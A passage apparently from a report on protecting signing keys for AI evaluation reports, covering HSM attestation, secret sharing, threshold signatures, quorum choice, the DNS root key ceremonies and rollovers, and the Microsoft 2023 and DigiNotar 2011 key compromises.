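Whether a key was ever exportable matters as much as whether it is exportable now. If a key was exportable on Monday, someone could have copied it before locking it on Tuesday, and a report of Tuesday's setting would not show this. The format therefore has separate entries for "not extractable" and "never extractable". It also records whether the HSM generated the key or imported it, since an imported key may have copies elsewhere.

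The evaluator's staff decide which facts go into the report, so a verifier should refuse one that omits something it needs. The verifier should also check where the certificate chain ends, because Fiset and colleagues allow the device's operator to replace the maker's certificate with its own, in which case the evaluator would be vouching for its own HSM. A FIPS Level 3 entry in the report describes only the HSM's current mode. The maker may have had that model certified for Level 2, or never submitted it for certification, so the verifier has to look up the FIPS certificate separately.

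The HSM does not sign anything with the reported key during this process. Fiset and colleagues deliberately omitted such a proof of possession, partly because an attacker could disguise a harmful message as a nonce and get the HSM to sign it. The verifier therefore has to trust the HSM to report its keys correctly. Even a correct report can describe a weak key, such as one that a chip with the ROCA flaw generated internally and never released.

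Where an HSM service can't produce such evidence, a human auditor has to watch. SSL.com, a certificate authority, explains its rules in *Bring Your Own Auditor Cloud HSM Attestation*. It accepts remote evidence from Google's cloud HSMs but requires a key ceremony for Amazon's, which it describes as lacking remote key attestation. The auditor must confirm that:

- the HSM and its firmware are genuine, certified to at least Level 2 and running in that mode, with no known vulnerabilities in the firmware version;
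- the software for the ceremony came from the manufacturer, and the auditor has verified its integrity;
- the connection to the HSM was encrypted, and each side authenticated the other;
- the HSM created the key internally, and the key has never been extractable or readable outside it;
- anyone who wants to use the key must authenticate first;
- the auditor was present throughout and saw no sign of foul play.

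These rules still cite FIPS 140-2. SSL.com has a commercial interest in them because it offers its own auditors for hire, though customers may choose someone else if SSL.com can check that person's auditing credentials in a public source.

The auditor can notice things that an HSM cannot report, such as an extra laptop in the room. But the auditor can't see inside the chip and depends on the HSM's own display or output for several items on the list. An evaluator whose reports might affect whether a model is released would do well to get evidence from both the auditor and the HSM, and let the regulator choose the auditor.

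### Backups and secret sharing

Barker and Barker advise against backing up most signing keys, even though an HSM can break. Losing a signing key does much less damage than losing a key that encrypts stored files, because anyone with the public key can still check old signatures. The evaluator can generate a new key pair and distribute the new public key. A backup is another copy that someone could steal, and it gives the signer an excuse to disown a document by blaming whoever held the backup. They suggest preparing a second key pair in advance and distributing its public key for use if the first becomes unavailable.

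They make an exception for keys that are hard to replace in time, such as a certificate authority's. If thousands of relying parties have built a trust root into their software, losing its signing key could leave them unable to accept new certificates until they update. After recovering a key from backup, the owner should use it only for the immediate need and replace it as soon as possible.

A backup in one safe can be stolen by one person or lost in one fire. Secret sharing reduces both risks. Adi Shamir's method, from 1979, hides the secret in a curve and gives each holder one point on it. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on, so the type of curve sets the quorum, which is the number of holders needed to recover the secret.

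Take a secret of 13 and a quorum of 3 of 5. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder on division by 17. The person who splits the secret picks two random numbers, here 10 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x².

The formula gives the secret at x = 0. Each holder's share is the remainder when f(x) is divided by 17. For holder 1, f(1) = 25, so the share is 8. For holder 2, f(2) = 41, so the share is 7. The other three shares are 10, 0 and 11.

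To rebuild the secret, holders 1, 2 and 3 work out where their parabola crosses x = 0. For these three positions, the calculation reduces to multiplying the shares by 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 8 − 3 × 7 + 1 × 10 = 13.

Any other three holders would also get 13, using different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone can compute only 24 − 21 = 3, so they know that the secret is 3 plus an unknown share. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret, so they learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have.

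The method has two weaknesses when the secret is a signing key. If holder 3 submits 11 instead of 10, the result is 14, and the basic scheme doesn't show who lied. More seriously, the computer that combines the shares ends up with the entire key. Whoever controls that computer at that moment can keep a copy and later sign without the quorum.

### Signing without assembling the key

In a threshold signature scheme, each holder uses its share of the key to produce part of the signature, without revealing the share. FROST is one such scheme for Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the common Ed25519 algorithm. The Internet Research Task Force published its specification, RFC 9591, in 2024.

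A simplified Schnorr signature has the form z = r + c × s, where s is the signing key, r is a fresh random number, and c is a challenge that comes from hashing the document together with a public value based on r. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 want to sign with the shares from the last example. They choose the random numbers 4, 9 and 6, and the challenge turns out to be 5. Each multiplies their share by the challenge and by the same multiplier as before, then adds their random number:

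- Holder 1: 4 + 5 × 3 × 8 = 124, which leaves 5.
- Holder 2: 9 + 5 × (−3) × 7 = −96, which leaves 6.
- Holder 3: 6 + 5 × 1 × 10 = 56, which leaves 5.

The pieces add up to 16. Someone with the whole key, 13, would have got the same answer. The random numbers add up to 19, which leaves 2, and 2 + 5 × 13 = 67, which leaves 16. But no computer handled the whole key in this calculation, and each holder's random number hides that holder's share.

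The relying party checks the result as if one person had signed. In this example, the public key is 8^13, which leaves 30 on division by 103, and the public value for the random numbers is 8^2 = 64. The check compares 8^16 with 64 × 30^5. Both leave 13, so the signature is valid. (This 13 matches the secret only by coincidence.)

The full FROST protocol needs two rounds of messages. In the first, the holders commit to their random numbers, and in the second they send their pieces of the signature. Each holder uses two random numbers per signature, which prevents an attacker from combining several signing sessions into a forgery. Holders must never reuse these numbers, because doing so would expose their shares of the key.

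Whether the whole key ever existed in one place depends on how the holders got their shares. RFC 9591 describes a trusted dealer who creates the key and splits it, and who therefore knows the whole key at the start. The alternative is distributed key generation, in which three holders might secretly choose 4, 11 and 15 and send one another shares of those numbers. The key is the sum modulo 17, which is 13, but nobody ever computes it. The RFC leaves the details of this procedure to other documents.

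NIST's threshold cryptography project invites researchers to submit schemes for public analysis, but a submission doesn't imply NIST's approval. An evaluator that adopted FROST today would also have trouble producing the HSM evidence described above, because that evidence concerns a key in one device. The IETF draft lets manufacturers add new kinds of entry, so an HSM could report on a share of a key instead, but verifiers would first have to agree on what those entries mean.

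Many HSMs can also require several staff members, say three, to insert their smart cards before the device will sign. This is much easier to run than FROST and works with ordinary keys. But the HSM enforces the rule, so an attacker who breaks into the device or finds a flaw in its firmware doesn't need the cards.

### Choosing the quorum

A larger quorum makes it harder for corrupt holders to produce a signature but easier for absences to prevent one. Suppose seven holders act independently, and each has a 10% chance of missing a given ceremony and a 5% chance of being corrupt. These rates are invented for illustration.

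With a quorum of 3, a ceremony fails if no more than two holders appear. The probability is

0.1^7 + 7 × 0.9 × 0.1^6 + 21 × 0.9² × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.00018,

or about 0.02%. The same kind of sum gives the probability that at least three holders are corrupt.

| Quorum | Too few attend | Enough are corrupt to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 0.00001% | 30% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
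| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% |
| 7 of 7 | 52% | Below 0.0000001% |

Raising the quorum from 3 of 7 to 5 of 7 makes a failed ceremony about 150 times as likely and a corrupt quorum about 1/600 as likely. That seems worthwhile for signing evaluation reports, since a failed ceremony probably means a delay of a few days, while a forged report could mislead a regulator. A key needed to revoke a stolen certificate overnight should have a lower quorum. The DNS root, which anchors the internet's naming system, uses both 3 of 7 and 5 of 7, for different tasks.

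Corrupt holders can also refuse to sign honest reports. If they do, each holder is unavailable with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%, and the chance that a 5-of-7 ceremony fails rises from 2.6% to 6.8%.

The assumption that key holders are independent matters more than the choice between these quorums. Suppose four of the seven work for the same company, and there is a 5% chance that its management orders all four to sign something false. The probability of a corrupt quorum for 3 of 7 then rises from 0.4% to about 5.4%, because those four can form a quorum by themselves. For 5 of 7, at least one of the other three holders must also be corrupt, which has a probability of about 14%. This brings the total probability to 0.7%, more than a thousand times the figure in the table.

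If the company employs only two holders, the 5-of-7 figure falls to about 0.006%. A good rule is therefore to keep the number of holders from any one organisation well below the quorum. Even seven holders from seven different companies may all receive the same court order if they are in one country, and a foreign relying party would be right to treat them as one holder. Holders can also be absent at the same time. For example, a fire alarm in an office shared by four holders would prevent a 5-of-7 ceremony.

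A quorum also doesn't ensure that anyone has read the document. Five honest people who approve whatever a clerk gives them could sign a false report, so the rules for approving content need separate attention.

### Use, retirement and destruction

The evaluator activates the key once relying parties have its certificate. Barker and Barker suggest that the owner of a private signing key should use it for at most about one to three years and then destroy it. They base these limits more on the chance that somebody gains access to the key, which increases with time, than on the strength of the mathematics. The public key can remain in use for years longer because people still need to check old signatures. A regulator reading a 2026 evaluation report in 2031 would therefore check its signature with the public key, even though the evaluator had already destroyed the private key.

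An evaluator that signs only a few reports a month can keep the HSM switched off in a safe between ceremonies. HSM clocks drift, and Fiset and colleagues advise against relying on them to enforce expiry dates, so someone has to track the key's age elsewhere. Barker and Barker require an inventory entry for each long-term key as soon as it exists. NIST also listed inventory management for keys and certificates among the additions to its 2020 revision.

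To destroy a key, the evaluator must destroy every backup and share. The secret in a 3-of-7 backup remains recoverable until at least five shares are destroyed, and in a 5-of-7 backup until at least three are. Witnesses can watch an HSM erase its memory but can't see whether a copy exists elsewhere, so they have to rely on the earlier evidence that the key was never extractable.

A copy stolen before the key was destroyed also remains dangerous, because the thief can backdate a forged report to when the key was active and the signature will be valid. Barker and Barker's remedy is a cryptographic timestamp from a separate service, which shows that a document existed by a certain time. A relying party can then reject any report signed with the old key that lacks a timestamp from the key's active period. If the owner discovers a theft and knows when it happened, relying parties can still accept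 reports timestamped before it.

### The Microsoft key

In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account. The board, a panel of US government and industry experts, interviewed Microsoft and 19 other organisations and individual experts.

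The key signed authentication tokens, which are short statements that a user has logged in. Mail servers rely on these tokens much as a regulator would rely on an attestation. Storm-0558, a group that the board links to the Chinese government, used the key to forge tokens and get into more than 500 individual accounts and mailboxes at 22 organisations. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

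Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys in its consumer system by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had automated key replacement in its business system but not yet in its consumer one. It also had no alarm to alert staff that an old key was still active. By May 2023, the key was 26 months past its planned retirement and about seven years old, more than twice the longest period that NIST's draft suggests.

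The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had listed its consumer and business public keys together because customers wanted a single place to look them up, but it did not adequately update the software that checked tokens to tell the two apart. Business mail servers therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, and that one key could open essentially any mailbox in the service. An evaluator could repeat this mistake by using separate keys for draft and final reports while its readers' software accepts either. The certificate has to state what a key may sign, and relying parties have to enforce that limit.

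Nobody has publicly established how the thieves got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider at the key's creation to an attacker with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure, which ended up on a less protected network. But it found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November and corrected its public statement in March 2024. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the key was stolen.

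The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written an alert for unusual activity in mailbox access logs, which the department could see only because it paid for a premium service. Microsoft's systems accepted tokens that the company had never issued, because they checked each token's signature but did not compare the token with a record of what the company had signed.

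The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers replace keys automatically and often, for example every month. It also recommended limiting each key to a narrower set of customers, recording issued tokens and storing keys in isolated systems, with dedicated HSMs where feasible. It accepted that traditional HSMs may not handle the signing volume of the largest services. An evaluator that signs a few reports a month can't cite volume as a reason to avoid an HSM.

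However, replacing keys frequently would help an evaluator less than it helps a cloud provider. Login tokens expire quickly, so a provider can soon stop accepting the old public key, which makes a stolen copy of the signing key useless. Evaluation reports have to remain checkable for years, so readers will go on accepting the old public key. If the matching signing key is stolen, readers can tell genuine reports from backdated forgeries only with a trustworthy timestamp or a record of issued reports.

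Microsoft's uncertainty about the date of the theft would also have been worse for an evaluator. If a key from 2016 had signed evaluation reports and its owner couldn't say when it was stolen, even reliable timestamps would not have shown which reports came before the theft. The board's advice on logs addresses this. The board wants providers to record every access to a private key and keep those records while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It suggests keeping some high-value logs for at least ten years.

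## How does the DNS root keep key generation, custody and signing apart?

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. It originally had little protection against forged answers, which an attacker can use to send people to a fake bank or redirect their email. DNSSEC, a later set of extensions, adds signatures to the answers, and all of those signatures depend on a single key at the top of the system. The people who look after this key publish their rules, scripts, logs and camera footage, so outsiders can study its custody in unusual detail.

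### One root and two keys

The DNS is a tree. The root zone at the top lists the top-level domains, such as .org and .jp, and each of those lists the names below it. Under DNSSEC, each level signs a statement about the next level's key, which produces a certificate chain from the root to .org to example.org.

A resolver is a server that looks up names for users, typically at an internet provider or a large company. Because every chain starts at the DNS root, a resolver needs only one trust root to check any signed name. Without a signed root, its operator would have to find and update a separate key for each of more than a thousand top-level domains.

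*Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) points out that no higher authority can vouch for the root's key. Every resolver that checks signatures must therefore hold its own copy of the public key. Someone who stole the signing key and could intercept a resolver's traffic could forge the answer for any name.

The DNS root uses two kinds of key for signing. The key signing key (KSK) signs the list of the root's current keys. The zone signing key (ZSK) is on that list and signs the root zone. To check the entry for .org, a resolver uses its copy of the public KSK to verify the list, takes the public ZSK from the list, and uses that to verify the entry.

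IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) assigns the two keys to different organisations. (IANA is the collective name for the internet's central registry functions.) Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) generates and keeps the KSK. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses. Verisign, a US company, generates and keeps the ZSK and signs the root zone with it.

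| Task | Who does it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the KSK | PTI, at a planned ceremony | Outside witnesses |
| Keep the KSK | PTI, in two facilities | Seven outsiders who hold shares for recovering a backup |
| Sign with the KSK | PTI | Three of seven outside officers |
| Supply the keys that the KSK signs | Verisign | PTI, which checks that they came from Verisign |
| Sign the root zone | Verisign | PTI, which must first have signed Verisign's key |

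One organization, PTI, handles key generation, custody and some of the signing. The DNS root keeps these tasks apart by involving outsiders in each one and by leaving everyday signing to another company.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows PTI to use the KSK only to sign the root's list of keys and to sign the KSK itself, as proof that PTI possesses it. To change the entry for .org, PTI would first have to put a ZSK of its own on the list. Verisign can sign any entry in the root zone, but it depends on PTI to keep Verisign's key on the list.

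That dependence is limited in time because each KSK signature is valid for at most 21 days. A 92-day quarter therefore needs at least five signatures, which Verisign receives in one batch and publishes in turn. If someone stole the ZSK, PTI could sign a new list without it, and resolvers would reject the old list once its last published signature expired. A thief who also took Verisign's unpublished signatures could keep using the stolen key for longer, though IANA normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead.

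### A ceremony in El Segundo

PTI uses the KSK at four ceremonies a year, two in California and two in Virginia. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents the one on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, where participants were due to sign Verisign's key for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old HSMs.

APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the outsiders who attend such ceremonies, describes them from inside the room. Together with IANA's rules, it gives the following sequence:

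1. Verisign sends PTI a key signing request, which contains the public keys for the coming quarter. PTI authenticates it, either through a link to the previous set of keys or by confirming it separately with recognised Verisign representatives.
2. Staff log everyone who enters and open the safes. The outsiders use their own metal keys to unlock deposit boxes inside. They check that the tamper-evident bags are intact and that the serial numbers match the record.
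3. Participants insert the smart cards of three crypto officers into the HSM, one at a time. Crypto officers are the seven outsiders whose cards activate the device. Enough of them must stay in the room for as long as it is active.
4. ICANN staff match the hash of the request, and the HSM signs the lists of keys. Staff send the signed response to Verisign.
5. Staff shut down the HSM, which deactivates the key, and put the equipment back in sealed bags.

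The hardware security module (HSM) never connects to a network. Outside participants don't touch the key material, and staff do all the signing, following a script that IANA publishes.

Anyone can download the record of the August ceremony. It includes the proposed script, staff's annotated copy, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the HSM. It also includes a complete copy of the signing computer's operating system and its hash. An outsider can compare the logged signatures with those that later appear in the root zone. This comparison would not expose a signature made secretly and shown only to a victim.

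The August record contains four signing logs instead of one, because PTI was about to replace the KSK. One log covers the signatures for moving to the new key, and another those for extending the existing phase. The other two cover signatures for backing out, so Verisign could have reversed the change without waiting for another ceremony.

### The published PIN

Each crypto officer's smart card has a PIN. IANA sets it to 11223344 on every card and prints it in the public policy.

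The PIN evidently isn't meant to keep people out. Anyone with three cards, an HSM and access to the room can sign, so security depends on keeping these from the wrong people. A secret PIN would add some protection if the cards were stolen, but if an officer forgot it or died, the card would be useless. PTI has chosen to rely on safes, seals, cameras and witnesses instead.

The crypto officers must come from separate organisations unaffiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, so no single employer can supply a quorum. But the officers keep only the metal keys to the deposit boxes, while PTI stores everything needed to activate the HSM, including the cards, inside its own facility.

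Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff are to drill open the boxes, film the event and prepare signed statements about it if the officers can't attend before the existing signatures expire. The officers may also send their keys ahead in tamper-evident packaging. PTI can therefore sign without three officers in the room, and a large enough group of dishonest employees could presumably do the same without an emergency.

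Those employees would have trouble hiding it, because they would have to get past the access controls and cameras, and witnesses at the next ceremony would see a drilled box or a seal with the wrong number. The 3-of-7 rule makes it hard to use the key secretly, while a threshold signature scheme such as FROST would make it mathematically impossible to sign without three holders. But with FROST, PTI would lose the key if five of the seven holders lost their shares. Every resolver must know this key in advance, so it is reasonable to put more weight on recovery.

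### Copies, couriers and recovery shares

PTI keeps the KSK in El Segundo, California, and in Culpeper, Virginia, with spare equipment at each site. If a fire destroyed one site, the other would still have a working key. PTI also makes backups, because the root KSK is very hard to replace.

When PTI generates a new KSK, it exports encrypted copies onto two smart cards or two backup HSMs for each facility. Employees in designated roles carry the copies between the sites in sealed, labelled bags. Nobody may publish the new key until every copy is in its safe. If the chain of custody breaks for any copy in transit, IANA treats the key as compromised and never puts it into service.

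This rule requires PTI to discard the key even without proof of theft, for example if a courier leaves a bag unattended for ten minutes and the seal still looks perfect. PTI can be this strict because no resolver relies on the key yet, so replacing it takes another ceremony and some travel. The same lapse with a key already in use would be much harder to fix.

A second key encrypts the backups. PTI divides that key among seven people by secret sharing, and any five of them can rebuild it. The holders must come from organisations independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign. Reading a backup therefore requires both five shares and a backup from a PTI safe. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. IANA requires a written procedure for the loss of two shares, since one more loss would leave only four, too few to rebuild the key.

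Crypto officers have the lower of the two quorums because PTI needs them four times a year. It needs the recovery shares only after every HSM has failed, when it can wait for a fifth person.

The HSMs have become less uniform. Until March 2024, the policy specified HSMs validated to Level 4, the top level of FIPS 140-2. IANA then widened it to cover models from Thales, and PTI may now also use an HSM validated to Level 3 of the newer FIPS 140-3, or one still under review for that level. Level 3 requires less physical protection, so PTI relies somewhat more on the guarded room around the HSM.

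Both facilities are in the United States. The representative who wrote APNIC's account worries that the US government could restrict access and keep out officers from other countries. Choosing seven officers from seven countries would then offer little protection. He suggests considering further sites, for example near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

After PTI takes a KSK out of service, it holds the key for 30 days and must then destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. It may not archive a copy.

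### Sixteen clean audits

Outside auditors examine PTI's handling of the KSK. IANA (2026) reports that the audit for the period ending 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row in which they found no exception, meaning no departure from the controls worth reporting. Those audits cover the pandemic, when normal ceremonies were impossible.

A clean audit is evidence that PTI follows its rules, but not that the rules are strong enough. If the rules allow staff to drill a box in an emergency, auditors would not count a properly documented drilling as an exception. A clean record can also include operational failures, such as a broken safe lock that once delayed a ceremony by two days.

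### Replacing a key that everyone already has

Most DNS operators can change a key in days because the operator of the zone above confirms the new one. The root has no zone above it, so PTI adds the new public key to the root's list of keys and signs the list with the old key. A resolver that follows the automatic procedure checks the list for at least 30 days, then adds the new key to its trust roots if the key is still there with a valid signature.

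Because of the waiting period, someone who wanted resolvers to adopt a false root key would have to keep control of the infrastructure for more than a month, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). But the delay doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen KSK directly, since a resolver that already trusts the key would immediately accept a forged list signed with it.

The root's key-signing key (KSK) has been replaced only twice since operators first signed the root in 2010, and the first replacement came a year late. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), by Verisign's Duane Wessels and ICANN's Roy Arends, describes what happened. The operators had planned the change for October 2017. In the preceding months, some resolvers began using a new signal to report which root keys they trusted, and the reports were confusing. Some resolvers listed keys that the root had never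 used. Others seemed to have the new key in one report and only the old one in the next, possibly because several resolvers shared an address.

ICANN postponed the change for a year to investigate. During that time, the operators contacted software developers who had failed to update the key in their code and resolver operators who apparently lacked it. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, concluded that it passed without major problems for end users but found many opportunities for improvement. Wessels is also a co-author of that study, so it isn't a fully independent judgement on Verisign's and ICANN's work.

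PTI intended to replace the key every three years after that. In 2021 the pandemic forced it to hold ceremonies with remote attendance, and in-person ceremonies resumed only in 2022. It had already changed its policy in April 2020 so that it could make signatures further in advance, keep them itself and give them to Verisign as needed. This protects against a long closure, but it also gives PTI more signatures to guard.

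In 2023, PTI generated a new KSK but retired it without using it to sign the root. The manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs that protected it, and the key would have lasted longer than the hardware. PTI bought HSMs from another vendor and generated the current key, KSK-2024, the following year. An evaluator that plans to use a key for ten years should therefore find out, before holding a key ceremony, how long the manufacturer will support the HSM.

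These delays kept the old key in service for eight years, from 11 October 2018 to 11 October 2026. The estimated working life in IANA's policy is five years, and NIST suggests one to three years for signing keys in general. According to an ICANN timeline on nog.fi, a network operators' site, the key was generated in 2016, so PTI had been guarding it for about ten years by then.

Both replacements kept the same algorithm, RSA, but ICANN's security advisers support a move to ECDSA (Hardaker, 2026, *SSAC Comments on Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover*).

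### Did the resolvers have the new key?

PTI put KSK-2024 on its website in July 2024 and in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before the key's first scheduled use for signing. Any resolver without the new key would fail to resolve names after the change, so the operators needed to know how many resolvers had adopted it. Their two measurements differed widely.

The first was the signal that had caused the 2017 postponement, and this time it behaved as expected. Few resolvers reported the new key before February 2025, and the number jumped once the key had been in the root zone for 30 days. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the reporting resolvers had it, and the curve closely matched the one from the first replacement. Wessels and Arends also found that about 3.5% still listed the root's original key, which PTI had revoked in 2019.

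The signal counts resolvers, but Huston notes that some resolvers serve millions of users while the one on his laptop serves only him, and that many send no signal at all. He therefore tried to measure users instead, through a system at APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

The system places a test in online advertisements. When a browser loads the advertisement, it looks up several names, each containing the number of a root key. A resolver that supports the test answers one kind of name normally if it trusts that key and returns an error if it doesn't. It does the reverse for a second kind. Two lookups for the old key identify users whose resolvers support the test, and another shows whether those resolvers trust the new key.

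In April 2026, more than a year after resolvers should have adopted KSK-2024, the test confirmed trust in the key for fewer than 20% of users behind resolvers that check signatures. Even among those whose resolvers seemed to support the test, it confirmed trust for slightly under half. After Huston added the reverse lookup for the new key on 20 April, confirmed trust fell from 17% to 12%, and 7% of users had resolvers that reported not trusting it. For some users both lookups succeeded, which should be impossible if every resolver involved supported the test.

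Huston called the result improbable and thought the error code was largely the cause. A device that receives this error usually tries another resolver, which may not support the test and may answer normally. The added lookup may also have caused more browsers to abandon the test.

The change itself was a better test than either measurement. The new key began signing at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. PTI is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

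If most of the users in Huston's test had lacked the new key, they would have lost access to nearly everything online that day, and the outage would have been obvious. The resolver signal was evidently the better guide. We still can't tell from it how many people depended on the last few per cent of resolvers, and ICANN's first announcement did not settle that either.

### Replacing the key in an emergency

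A planned key replacement takes years, but PTI also has to be ready for a stolen or lost key. IANA requires it to be able to publish an interim trust root within 48 hours and generate a permanent one at a ceremony within 90 days. If both facilities are out of reach, staff are to generate a temporary key in another HSM elsewhere and film themselves doing so.

If the key is stolen rather than lost, PTI still has it and can use it to introduce a new key and revoke the stolen one. But the thief can also use it to introduce a false replacement, which may be why IANA expects the automatic procedure to work only in "favorable circumstances".

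After a loss, nobody can use the old key to sign a revocation or introduce a successor, so the operator of every resolver has to install the new public key by hand. PTI would discover the loss no later than the next ceremony, when Verisign should still have enough signatures for at least 33 days. PTI has two days to publish a new key and must give operators at least 30 days to install it, which leaves one day to spare.

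Operators probably would not all manage this in 30 days. When PTI put KSK-2024 on its website in July 2024, only a few resolvers adopted it before the automatic procedure took over the following February. There was no urgency then, and an emergency would get far more attention, but many operators have never installed a root key by hand. Both replacements so far were planned, so nobody has tried the emergency version on the live root.

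Publishing a successor key early helps with this. From February 2025, most resolvers trusted both keys, so PTI could have switched to the new one quickly if an HSM failure had destroyed the old one. A burglary might still have compromised both, because PTI kept them in the same two facilities, and so might a mathematical attack, because both used RSA.

### What an evaluator could copy

An organisation that signs AI evaluation reports could adopt the two-key arrangement with few changes and no new technology. It would keep one key offline and use it four times a year to certify a working key for signing the reports. If someone stole the working key, the organisation could certify another without asking regulators to install a new trust root. It could also let outsiders hold the keys to its deposit boxes, publish its scripts and footage, and discard any new key whose chain of custody breaks.

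The root KSK signs a few predictable lists a year, and the people in the room can check a list by matching its hash with Verisign's request. This ceremony would not protect evaluation reports in the same way, because three crypto officers could not tell from a report's hash whether its findings are right.

Short-lived signatures don't work well for evaluation reports either. A resolver can reject a 22-day-old signature because Verisign will already have published a fresh one, but evaluation reports must stay checkable for years. Every few weeks, the evaluator could publish a new signed list of the reports it still stands behind, but someone would have to keep signing it for as long as anybody uses the reports.

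The automatic procedure for replacing the DNS trust root works because resolvers query the root constantly and receive the new key throughout the 30 days. It would work poorly for a regulator that reads three reports a year, which would see almost nothing in that time. But an evaluator with 40 regulators and customers could phone them all in an afternoon and read out the hash of its new key, which PTI can't do for the operator of every resolver on the internet.

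## How do web certificates and software signing reveal a misused key?

PTI can have witnesses watch each use of the DNS root's KSK because it uses the key only four times a year. The companies that issue website certificates sign all day, mostly by machine, and nobody can watch every signature. After an intruder broke into one of these companies in 2011, engineers developed a way to find bad signatures after they are made. It relies on browsers refusing certificates that nobody has published. Software projects now use a similar method, and an AI evaluator could too.

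### Many authorities and a few browser makers

A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority (CA) that links a public key to the site's domain name. CAs use two levels of key, much as the DNS root does. A CA keeps its root key offline and uses it rarely, to certify intermediate keys. The intermediate keys are kept in HSMs connected to the servers that handle customers' requests. If somebody misuses an intermediate key, the CA can revoke that key's certificate and certify a new intermediate key under the same root.

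On the web, any CA can vouch for any name, whereas in the DNS only the operator of .org can vouch for names that end in .org. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper on the 2011 break-in by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, put the number of CAs that a browser trusted at about 600 and concluded that the system was only as secure as the weakest of them. A website therefore gains little by choosing a careful CA, because an attacker can seek a certificate for the same name from a less careful one.

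The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, adopted common rules in November 2011 as *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011) and has revised them many times since. The latest edition, *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), requires a CA to follow a prepared script when it generates a root key. The CA must either have a qualified auditor watch the whole ceremony or film it, and in both cases the auditor must report on whether the CA followed its procedure.

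The Forum can't punish a CA that breaks these rules. Security Boulevard's *What Are the Baseline Requirements* (2022) explains that each major browser maker sets its own conditions for including a root in its software, one of which is compliance with the Forum's requirements. If a browser maker removes a root, the certificates that depend on it stop working for that browser's users. A handful of companies therefore decide which roots are trusted for nearly everyone on the web.

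### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the breach. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, gives the dates of the interception.

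| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder breaks into DigiNotar's web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the protected network that holds the CA servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | A routine test finds certificates that are missing from DigiNotar's records, and staff revoke the ones they know of |
| 4 August | Attackers start actively using a false Google certificate |
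| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust, and most browser makers that had not yet done so follow |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and said the list was incomplete. Attackers could use the one for Google to pose as Gmail and read what users sent. Browsers checked that certificate with DigiNotar's servers from 298,140 different internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The address count is only a rough measure of the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers never made the check.

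DigiNotar had passed its audits. PricewaterhouseCoopers certified that the company's management system met two European standards for CAs. In a mailing-list exchange with Wilson (2011), who handled CA matters for Mozilla, a participant quoted the auditor's "reasonable assurance" that DigiNotar protected its keys "throughout their life cycles" and asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting the firm's reports. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) had warned in an earlier report on DigiNotar that "errors or fraud may occur and not be detected".

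The assurance may even have been right about custody. DigiNotar kept its keys in an HSM in a physically secured room, and the intruder did not need to remove them. Once staff activated a key by inserting a smart card, the CA servers could get signatures from the HSM, and the intruder had taken over all eight servers. Some keys must have been active during the break-in, because the servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, but DigiNotar had no records of when staff had inserted the cards. The card for one CA, which served retail payments, had reportedly been in a vault the whole time. If so, control of that CA's server would not have been enough to issue a certificate.

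Staff couldn't reconstruct what the HSM had signed either, because the CA servers stored their own logs and the intruder had tampered with them. The software may also have been able to produce certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, so thousands of honest customers had to replace theirs.

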